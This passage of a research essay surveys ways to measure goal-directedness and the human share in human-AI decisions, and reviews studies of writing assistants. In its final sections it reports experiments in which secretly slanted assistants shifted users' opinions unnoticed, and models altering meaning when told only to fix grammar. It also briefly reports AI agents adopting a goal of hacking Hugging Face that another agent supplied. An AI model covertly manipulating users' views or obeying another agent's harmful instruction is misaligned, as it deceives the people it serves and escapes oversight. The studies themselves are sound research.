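Another theorem applies when nearer variables carry all the information that connects a decision to a distant outcome. The score for the nearer variables is then at least as high as the score for the distant outcome, because we can assign each near state the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. For example, if a journal's decision depends only on whether the experiment succeeds, an auditor who suspects that the person wants a publication can measure the person's score for success without waiting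 for the journal. However, the auditor can't tell from that score whether the person wants success for its own sake.

### Scores on a windy cliff

For tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues provide an algorithm that starts with a guess at β and computes the corresponding model policy. It raises β if the real system achieves more utility than the model and lowers β if it achieves less. This converges on the right answer when the utility function is known. If the function is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts a neural network that represents it. The algorithm can then get stuck on a function that isn't the best, so the result is a lower bound.

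They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but most of the top row is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent up an extra square. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment used policies that make a random mistake with probability ε. At ε = 0.1 the score for the true reward was 2.4, at 0.5 it was 0.20, and at 0.7 it was 0.003. With the utility function unknown, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10. The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four:

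| Squares in the goal | Score, true reward | Score, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, so the score for the true reward generally falls as the task gets easier, although it rises a little at four squares. The score for an unknown utility function stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. The policy therefore looks strongly directed at reaching those squares alone, which is a narrower and harder goal than the one its designers set.

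The first row shows that the second score is only a lower bound. If the neural network could represent the true reward, that score should be at least as high as the first, but the search found nothing better than 34.3 on average. The score also drops sharply, from 37.8 for a perfect policy to 2.4 for one that errs one time in ten. This is probably because such a policy errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, while MEG's model policies err least where a mistake loses the most reward. MEG can give a low score to a system that is pursuing the goal but whose mistakes don't follow this pattern.

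### Scores at the approval desk

Here the decision is which button to press, and the goal is success. For someone who sees only the recommendation, the recommended experiment succeeds 90% of the time and the other succeeds 10% of the time. The model policies press the recommended button with some probability p. The follower always presses it, so p = 1 predicts her perfectly and she scores 0.69. The random overrider presses it 90% of the time, so the best p is 0.9. This leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty, and her score is 0.69 − 0.325 = 0.37. The informed chooser sees which experiment is good, always presses its button and scores 0.69.

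The follower fails 100 more times in a thousand runs than the informed chooser, but they get the same score because MEG compares the follower's choices with what a person could achieve using the same inputs. The follower would still score 0.69 if the AI were right only 51% of the time.

If the right answer is on a sheet of paper beside the screen, and the follower could read it but doesn't, then the identity of the good experiment counts among her inputs. Someone who wants success and can see the answer doesn't need the recommendation, so the model policies now press the good button with probability p, whatever the screen shows. The follower presses the good button 90% of the time, like an informed person who makes a mistake on one run in ten. Her score falls to 0.37, although she presses the same buttons as before.

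An auditor with only the log, by contrast, must treat the recommendation as the only input. The informed chooser matches the recommendation 90% of the time and therefore scores 0.37, the same as the random overrider.

Trying a second goal reveals more. Suppose everybody can see both the recommendation and the right answer, and the analyst compares the goal of success with the goal of running whatever the AI recommends:

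| Person | Score for success | Score for matching the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Random overrider | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Informed chooser | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The goal of matching the AI predicts the follower's behaviour better than the goal of success does, and the reverse is true of the informed chooser. This is close to the distinction that *Cyborgism* needed, but the analyst must know the right answers, and the people must have had access to them. If the follower had no access, her lower score for success would reflect missing information, not a lack of interest in success.

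The table still doesn't distinguish the habitual follower from the trusting one, because MEG covers only the situations that arise. After the supplier's change, the habitual follower fails on most runs. If the recommendation is her only input, she still scores 0.69 for the goal of success, because consistently choosing the worse option counts as much as consistently choosing the better one. The trusting follower, who now tosses a coin, drops to zero. The signed version partly corrects this by giving the habitual follower −0.69, but the trusting follower, who adapted, still scores no better than chance.

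An analyst can also score the AI, by treating the person as part of its surroundings and the recommendation as its decision. If the good experiment counts as the AI's input, the AI scores 0.37 for success with the follower. With the informed chooser it scores zero, because its recommendations don't affect the result. That fits the idea of the human as "the only one steering". But the AI also scores 0.37 with the random overrider, and would even if she accepted only 51% of its recommendations. A party with very little influence can have a high score because MEG measures how well a goal predicts the party's choices.

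### Reading goals from internal states

Because behaviour is limited as evidence, some researchers look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, test whether an interpretation of a system is consistent instead of how well it predicts behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world. The analyst must know the system's internal states and how they change, and tries to assign a belief to each state. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, Bayes' rule would produce the new belief from the old one. If the system's actions are also the best ones for some goal given those beliefs, the system and its interpretation together count as an agent.

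At the desk, the follower's state after seeing "A" on the screen could represent a 90% belief that A will work, which makes pressing A the best action for success. A 70% belief would fit just as well, as would a belief that A will probably fail combined with a wish for failure. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so the habitual follower still counts as an agent after the supplier's change, with an outdated model of the AI.

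Even the random overrider might qualify under Biehl and Virgo's definition. If her dice count as an input, an analyst could attribute to her the belief that a certain roll reveals when the AI is wrong, and her reversals would be rational given that belief. They present the definition as one example among several possible ones. Few real people would meet it, because it requires exact belief updating and optimal action and so excludes anyone who reasons only approximately.

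Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a more modest internal test. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system has internal states, so past inputs can affect its response, but it transforms information in a fixed way. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes as a result of the system's own activity. Kagan and colleagues argue that being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

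A person who presses whatever the screen shows is using a Class I process. But Kagan and colleagues classify a system by the most complex process it contains, so everyone at the desk belongs to Class III because they have brains that learn. The test could rule out some machines as agents, but it cannot show whether a person is steering. The borders between the classes are also uncertain in places. For example, the paper puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

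Another approach is to train a classifier, called a probe, to recognise goals inside neural networks. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and used a classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature inside a network, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence against probes in general, since it used raw weights from very simple networks. Earlier work that they criticise, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, used activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input.

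### Language models

MEG is hard to apply to a language model. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input receives the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, because some utility function rewards exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The analyst has to choose targets outside the text, such as the contents of a file or the balance of an account, and be able to run other policies in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues also expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments.

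Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method that Tom Everitt and colleagues designed for language models. It first estimates what a model can do in controlled conditions. It then works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities and compares this with what the model does on a full task. The shortfall indicates how far the model is failing to use its abilities. This would help with the follower's two scores. The experimenter would first ask her only to find the right answer. Her failure to look for it during ordinary runs would count against her only if she could find it when asked.

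Most tests of AI agents measure success at a task that the tester has set. Lassiter and Bent describe a common score for navigation, in which an agent gets half marks if its path to the destination is twice as long as the shortest one, and no marks if it never arrives. Levine cites a measure based on how long tasks take a skilled human. In May 2026, the best AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take such a person about sixteen hours. Levine points out that this measure tracks agency without defining what a goal is. A system could do badly on either measure because it lacked ability or because it was pursuing a different goal.

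An analyst cannot tell where an instruction came from by measuring how well a system follows it, even if the score is perfect. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent had supplied that goal. An analyst who included the instruction among the targets might predict the agents' actions very well, but the score would be the same if a person had written the instruction.

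### Is goal-directedness relative to the observer?

Changing the list of inputs or the description of a device has already changed several scores without changing anyone's behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a choice about each of these four conditions before judging whether a system is an agent. Abel and colleagues call the set of choices a reference frame.

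The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick that can count as part of the person holding it or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. At the desk, someone could likewise draw the boundary around the follower alone or the follower and the AI together. The follower alone, with the recommendation as her input, scores 0.69. The pair takes the state of the world as its input and presses the good button 90% of the time, so it scores 0.37.

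Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as the blueprint and thermometer examples showed. The observer also needs a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, for deciding which goals count, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer's choice. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself must change. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to future work.

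Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion from cases that they think MEG handles badly. In one, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They object that any system is then goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. But MEG gives every strategy in that grid a score of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, which is reasonable here because there is no cheese to find.

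Their objection about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want it now or later. Adding such a detail to the goal may not change any prediction in the grid, in which case the mouse's behaviour there can't show which goal it has. The same problem arises with the follower's obedience. If she sees only the recommendation, the goal of succeeding and the goal of matching the AI both predict every press, and both score 0.69.

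They also describe two mice that respond to each other's choices, which creates a loop that an ordinary causal model cannot represent. If each mouse responds to the other's previous move, the loop becomes a sequence, which removes part of the difficulty. But each mouse may still be reasoning about the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This matters for any AI that learns from its user while the user learns from it. An analyst can hold one party's decision rule fixed and score the other, but this leaves out how each would respond to changes in the other.

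Agency can depend on a frame and still be a property of the system. Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because they think it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead. A car's speed is relative to a frame, but two police officers who both measure it relative to the road will agree on it. Similarly, two analysts who agree on the inputs, the decision and the goal will calculate the same MEG from the same policy.

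Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that users make their assumptions explicit and keep to suitable settings. The reply is stronger if there is a way to choose between frames, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be one. New situations can help with that choice. Before the supplier's change, both success and obedience predicted the habitual follower's behaviour perfectly. After it, predictions based on obedience would still be right, but those based on success would be wrong on every run. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under such changes to separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

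Because the score depends on the frame, a specification of which systems to avoid has to state the frame. It would have to name the decision, everything the person could have observed, the goals to compare, the situations in which to test them, and whether doing worse than chance counts against her. People could still argue that the frame was a bad one, but they could do so before anyone had seen a score. If the employer chose the frame afterwards, it could leave the sheet with the right answers off the list of things the follower could see, and her score for success would rise from 0.37 to 0.69.

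## An information measure of the human share in a decision

MEG needs a goal to test, and the score at the approval desk changed with the choice of goal and with the list of things the follower could have seen. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a measure that doesn't require an auditor to guess anybody's goal. In this model, the human's contribution is whatever an auditor who knew everything the machine had worked out still couldn't predict about what the joint system does. The paper illustrates the model with autonomous weapons, where governments promise to keep a human in the loop.

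### What remains once the machine's part is known

ResQu follows information through four stages. In acquisition, the human and the machine each measure the world, and either may detect things the other can't. In analysis, each uses its measurements to judge how probable the possible states of the world are, and in action selection, each chooses an action. Each can also use the other's results as evidence. In implementation, the design of the system determines how the two choices combine. For example, a car with emergency braking may override its driver, while an alarm leaves the response to its operator.

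Let Y stand for all the machine's variables, from its measurements to the action it selects, and Z for the action that the system carries out. H(Z) is the entropy of that action. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who already knows Y. The human share is

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

It is 0 when the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 when they carry no information about it.

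At the desk, A and B each run half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit whoever presses the button. If the recommendation is the AI's only relevant variable, the follower's share is 0, and the random overrider and the informed chooser each have a share of 0.469 because each departs from the recommendation on one run in ten.

### A weapon operator's share

The example in the ResQu paper is a weapon system that detects objects, one in five of which is a legitimate target. Machine and operator each measure a different property of an object, and the readings for targets and other objects overlap. A detector's sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, in standard deviations. Being right about a target is worth one and a half times as much as being right about anything else. With a sensitivity of 2 for the machine and 1 for the operator, the paper's formulas give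 the following:

1. The machine labels 69% of the targets and 7% of the other objects as targets. An object with that label really is a target 72% of the time, and an object without it is a target 8% of the time.
2. An operator who makes the best use of both the label and her own reading fires at 92% of the objects labelled as targets and at fewer than 1% of the rest.
3. Someone who knows only the label has 0.135 bits of uncertainty left about whether she fires, out of 0.691 bits in total.
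4. Her share is 0.135 / 0.691, or about 20%.

The operator can veto every shot and order any shot the machine advises against, yet the machine's label accounts for four-fifths of the uncertainty about what she does. Douer and Meyer report that the human share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and comes very close to zero at three times. The share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she objects, provided she makes the same decisions in time. Similarly, replacing the gate with a switch at the rewired desk changed no results.

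The human share also rises when the operator and the designer disagree about values. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. If their thresholds for firing are similar, her share is less than 10%. If her threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, perhaps because she is much more worried about hitting civilians, her share rises to between 40% and 50%. This is a point in the measure's favour, since an operator whose aims differ from the designer's has good reason to overrule even an excellent machine.

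All these figures depend on probabilities, which an analyst must derive from known properties of the system or estimate from a long record. ResQu therefore assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that the probabilities stay the same over time, and ergodic, meaning that averages over one long record match those probabilities. Learning and fatigue break the assumption. If someone works at the desk for 500 runs as an informed chooser and then for 500 as a follower, the combined log contains 5% overrides and gives a share of 0.286, although her share was 0.469 in the first half and 0 in the second. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilizes.

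### Noise counts as contribution

The random overrider's whole share comes from her dice. Someone who ignored the screen and tossed a coin on every run would have an even higher share, 1, although only half of her experiments would succeed. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, and conclude that the remaining uncertainty "is only due to human subsystem variables". In a sense that is true of the random overrider, since she rolls the dice, but it doesn't follow that she is directing anything.

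A better AI also reduces the informed chooser's share, even though she never looks at the screen. Her share is 0.881 when the AI is right 70% of the time, 0.081 at 99%, and zero at 100%, because she and the AI then always agree. Douer and Meyer describe the quantity as the human's "unique" contribution, and someone who independently reaches the same answer as the machine adds little that is unique. An employer deciding whether to keep the job might want this number, but it is less useful for determining who steers, because a person can make every choice herself and still have a share of zero.

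The paper presents the share as a measure of causal responsibility, but the formula uses only joint probabilities. An intervention can supply some of the missing causal information. If a technician secretly sets the recommendation by tossing a coin, the informed chooser's share rises to 1, because her presses are now unrelated to the screen, while the random overrider's share stays at 0.469. But the coin tosser's share also stays at 1, so noise still counts as contribution.

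An auditor who later learns which experiment was the good one can distinguish informed choices from random ones. She calculates how much uncertainty about the button remains when she knows the recommendation, then subtracts how much remains when she also knows the good experiment. Knowing the good experiment removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the informed chooser's button but none about the random overrider's, because her dice are unrelated to which experiment was good.

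| Person | Share in ordinary runs | Share when a coin sets the recommendation | Bits explained by the good experiment, ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random overrider | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Informed chooser | 0.469 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Coin tosser | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column ranks people correctly if they want success. But someone might want A on some days and B on others, for reasons unrelated to success, and press accordingly. She would score zero in that column too, unless the auditor replaced the good experiment with her wishes. Wishes are the better variable because the source of agency is the party whose preferences steer the outcome, but few employers record them. If someone wants B every day and presses it on every run, H(Z) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero, although she alone determines the outcome.

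### Errors in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested ResQu on people in two experiments. They compared the human share that a perfectly rational person would have with the share they measured and with the participants' own estimates.

In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and either accepted it as intact or rejected it as defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's verdict. Half the students had an easy version of the visual task (sensitivity 2.3) and half had a hard version (sensitivity 1). Every student did 100 trials with a strong classifier, which was right 87% of the time, and 100 with a weak one, which was right 69% of the time.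 The first 50 trials with each classifier were mainly for learning.

| Student's sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity | Optimal share | Measured share | Best joint sensitivity | Observed joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Three of the measured shares are fairly close to the optimal ones. The exception is the group with the hard visual task and the strong classifier. These students should have nearly always followed the light, but they relied too much on what they saw, and their share was almost four times the optimum. Student and classifier together had a sensitivity of 2.0, below the classifier's own 2.3, so the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles. Most of their measured share therefore came from harmful interference,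 as the random overrider's does.

The second experiment involved 30 other students, all with the hard visual task and strong classifiers. One classifier's threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other's favored catching defects so heavily that it also flagged 65% of the intact items, and its red light was right only about half the time. With the matching classifier, the students' measured share was 43%, while a rational person's would be 12%. With the mismatched one, the shares were 85% and 73%. The students' share was again far above the rational level when the classifier was well matched and better than they were at the task. With the mismatched classifier, the joint sensitivity was 1.0, so on average the students did no better than they could have done alone.

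Across the six conditions, the average measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the optimal ones, which strongly supports the model's predictions about what raises or lowers the share. But a correlation can be high even when the levels are wrong, and the average share was at least 43% in every group, including the two whose optimum was 12%.

Comparing the actual share with the optimal share partly solves the noise problem. At the desk, the random overrider has no evidence of her own, so her optimal share is 0 and her actual share of 0.469 is all excess. The informed chooser's optimal share is 0.469, the same as her actual share. But if the random overrider also had the right answers and still used dice, her actual share would match the optimum too, so an auditor also has to check performance, as Douer and Meyer did with joint sensitivity.

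### How people judged their own share

After using each classifier, the students rated on a seven-point scale how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer combined the answers into a score for how much each student felt she had contributed. In the first experiment, the average score rose with the measured share, from 2.5 for the group with the hard task and strong classifier to 4.9 for the group with the easy task and weak classifier. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution "quite accurately".

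That conclusion is a little too strong. The match appears after the authors normalised both sets of averages, which removes any general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. If the questionnaire scale is read as 0% to 100%, every group in the first experiment rated its contribution between 12 and 22 percentage points below the measured share. Agreement with a questionnaire item is not a percentage, so this is only a hint that people underestimated themselves. In the second experiment the normalised values were identical, but there were only two of them, and any standard rescaling of two averages gives identical values if both measures rank the same condition higher.

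In the first experiment, the students who interfered most harmfully rated their own contribution lower than any other group did, although their measured share was 46% and should have been 12%. They seem to have known that the classifier was better than they were, but not how often they were overruling it needlessly. A statistical analysis of the ratings fits this explanation, since in both experiments the students' sense of contribution depended more on their opinion of the classifier's ability than on their measured share.

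Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, worry about the opposite mistake, in which users overrate their own part in a human-automation team and underrate the machine's. They designed an experiment with a simulated self-driving car to study this bias. Both errors could exist, since a driver who feels in command of a car has a different experience from a student who sees a light beside every rectangle and gets immediate feedback.

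### Blame for obeying a reliable alarm

Outsiders may judge the human share differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies ResQu to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. A sensor alerts the control room when a tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month across all the tanks, a faulty sensor reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

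With nearly five true alerts per tank per day, an alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator remembers the tank as full, an alert means it is empty in 99.8% of cases. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average, assuming a typical milk level, and climbing up to inspect an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. An operator who doubts an alert therefore faces an expected cost of about 11 shekels for pressing the button and about 748 for checking. The best policy is always to press, which makes the operator a follower with a share of zero in the decision.

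Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the factory. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible, and a production-line worker took a similar view. In another incident, the operator doubted a correct alert and caused a short delay by going to check. The supervisor, the financial officer and the production-line worker held him responsible for that loss too.

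The authors compare this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what other people do by their character instead of their situation. They rightly call the responses anecdotal, since there was one person in each role. The laboratory study doesn't clearly support the comparison either. Douer and colleagues cite it as evidence that people tend to hold others more responsible than themselves, but Douer and Meyer conclude in the later version that the two kinds of rating were similar after normalisation. The raw scores for another person were higher, but the question was also different. The students rated whether "a human remains responsible" for the process, and someone could agree with that while believing that the human contributes very little.

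The managers also had a reason for their verdict on the first incident. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours. The supervisor was away from the control room, but the operator could have called him. A policy of always pressing the button can be best on average and still be wrong in a case where the operator could get better information by phone. The operator's average share of zero does not show whether he should have called.

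### Judging a single decision

Investigators usually want to know about one event. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether a person should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. Many warning systems raise so many false alarms that ignoring one can be sensible.

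An older model by Chockler and Halpern, which the ResQu paper discusses, assigns responsibility by counting changes. An agent's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's action decisive. If the action was already decisive, N is 0 and the responsibility is 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one voter became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. At the desk, the person's press always decides which experiment runs, so all three people get 1. Applying the model to the AI is more informative, because a different recommendation would have changed what the follower or the random overrider pressed, but not what the informed chooser pressed. To apply it this way, however, the investigator must already know how each person would have reacted to the recommendation they didn't see.

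Douer and Meyer decided against using this model to design systems because it is deterministic and needs a known set of actions. For past events, their 2023 paper keeps the entropy ratio as an average over repeated decisions and adds two measures for a single decision.

The first measures the person's share of the information. The investigator works out three estimates of the probabilities: one from the machine's evidence alone, one from the person's evidence alone, and one that combines them as a rational person would. She then compares the combined estimate with the other two, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If D_machine and D_human are the distances from the combined estimate to the machine's and the person's, the share is

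D_machine / (D_machine + D_human).

The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger her share.

The other measure is how reasonable her action was. It is e^U for the action she took divided by e^U for the best available action, where U is the action's expected utility given the combined estimate. The best action scores 1, and much worse ones score close to 0.

Douer and Meyer give an example in which a machine reports a signal, such as a fraud, but the person's own observation strongly suggests that there is none. The probability of a signal would be 72% based on the machine's report alone, 1% based on her own evidence alone, and 8% based on both. She rejects the report, but the signal turns out to be real and she loses 20 points. Her share of the information is 79%. Her decision still scores 1 for reasonableness because, given an 8% chance of a signal, rejecting the report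 had an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it −8.4.

These measures distinguish the two people at the desk whose average shares were the same. Suppose the AI recommends A when B is the good experiment, and both people press B. The informed chooser has conclusive evidence, so her share of the information is 1 and her action scores 1. The random overrider has no evidence, so the combined estimate is the AI's and her share is 0. With success worth 1 and failure 0, B has an expected utility of 0.1 under that estimate and A has 0.9, so her action scores e^0.1 / e^0.9, or 0.45.

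If success is worth 10 instead, the same press scores 0.0003. Only the units of her preferences have changed, so the number means little until somebody justifies the scale. An investigator could still use the ranking of the actions, which is the same on either scale. MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to avoid this kind of dependence on scale.

The information share is also limited because it describes what an ideal reasoner would have concluded from the evidence, which may differ from what the person did with it. Someone who knows that B is the good experiment but obediently presses A still has an information share of 1. Only the low score for her action shows that she didn't use what she knew. On a run where the AI happens to be right, the same obedience would get a perfect score on both measures, and neither would show that she wasn't steering.

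### Shares of a generated text

The entropy ratio can also be tried on writing. Suppose a user of Loom sees four continuations of a paragraph and is equally likely to pick any of them. Someone who has seen all four still has 2 bits of uncertainty about which one will go into the document. If there were 200 bits of uncertainty about the paragraph before the model wrote anything, the user's share is 2/200, or 1%. The figure would be the same if the user picked by rolling a four-sided die, because the ratio does not measure whether the selections consistently favour one direction.

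A person who types a request and accepts the first draft has a share of zero, however detailed her request was. The draft is one of the machine's variables, and anyone who knows the draft knows the output. Conditioning on everything the machine produced removes any human influence that passed through the machine. That makes sense for an inspector beside a warning light, who acts after the machine, but much less sense for a writer, who acts before it and may be the source of the goal.

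To measure the writer's contribution, an analyst can reverse the question and ask how much knowing the request reduces uncertainty about the text. Dividing that reduction by the total uncertainty about the text gives Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which Douer and Meyer describe as related to their own measure. Suppose a user asks for an essay either for or against a new airport, with equal probability, and the model always complies. Her request supplies 1 bit, or 0.5% of the information in a 200-bit essay. If the analyst instead defines the output as the side the essay takes, the same request accounts for 100% of it.

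Both figures are correct, and they correspond to the two senses of "source of agency". The model made nearly all the choices of wording, and the user determined the position the essay took. An analyst who reports a human share of a text therefore has to name the feature that matters. The analyst also has to decide whether the request was the user's own, because the calculation would give the same 100% if the assistant had persuaded the user the day before to oppose the airport.

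## Writing assistants that shift what their users think

A person can accept or edit every sentence of a text, sign it, and still express a view she picked up from her writing assistant. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often this happens by giving people assistants with a hidden slant.

### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 American adults reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a mock-up of Reddit. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

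The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to explain why social media is good for society (508 participants) or bad for it (491). One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model tended to go along with a writer who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted another just before the writer's latest sentence. Of the complete sentences the model suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

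Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants in the control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These two ratios come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences was about 44% with the favourable assistant, compared with 28% in the control group.

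Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the model. Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38, but those who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20.

In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both differences were small, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Roughly one in ten users of the favourable assistant gave a favourable answer they would not otherwise have given, and most people's answers probably didn't change.

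Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose own view it matched, 10% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. This grouping is approximate because Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask about people's earlier opinions until the end of the study, when the assistant had already slightly affected the answers. They waited so that participants would not commit to a position before writing, so they could compare groups but could not observe individuals changing their minds.

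In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". By then, the team had found the same effect with another topic.

### Opinions before and after

The effect has persisted with models newer than GPT-3. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

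In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in schools with an assistant that favoured the tests. In the second, the assistant opposed the death penalty and opposed letting convicted criminals vote, and it supported genetically modified crops and fracking. *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (Folhapress, 2026) reports that only 30.8% of participants rejected the suggestions in the first experiment and 35.3% in the second. Americans associate some of these positions with the left and others with the right, so the result doesn't depend on the assistant favouring one political side.

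The second experiment also recorded people's opinions before they wrote, which fills the main gap in the 2023 design. Their views moved towards the assistant's by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The shift also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggested words, so counting the model's words in their essays would not detect it.

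In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues proposed several explanations, including that the suggestions might contain persuasive arguments and that people might infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. They thought arguments could not be the whole explanation, because the slant was visible from the first sentence and did not build up gradually. But one good argument at the start could produce the same pattern. The 2026 study has better evidence that arguments are not enough. According to its abstract, as posted on the research blog beSpacific, the assistant had more influence than similar suggestions shown as static text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 co-writing sessions, describes how this might work. Suggestions gave writers ideas, which they then developed while feeling in full control.

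Naaman told Scientific American that people's attitudes still shifted when the team warned them, before or after the task, that the AI was biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by contrast, warnings reduced how far participants adopted an AI's bias when they classified tissue samples in a made-up medical diagnosis. The results probably differ because a person can check an AI's diagnosis against the sample in front of her, while someone writing about fracking has no similar way to check what she would have thought without the assistant.

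### Slants that the user didn't ask for

The researchers in these experiments chose strong slants on purpose, but ordinary assistants can also change the meaning of a text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. Heavy users were also more likely to report that the writing was not in their own voice, so some of them noticed a change.

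Abdulhai and colleagues also had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, before such tools were widespread. The models changed the essays' meaning a lot and mostly in the same direction, while human revisions of the same essays had changed it a little and in various directions. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar.

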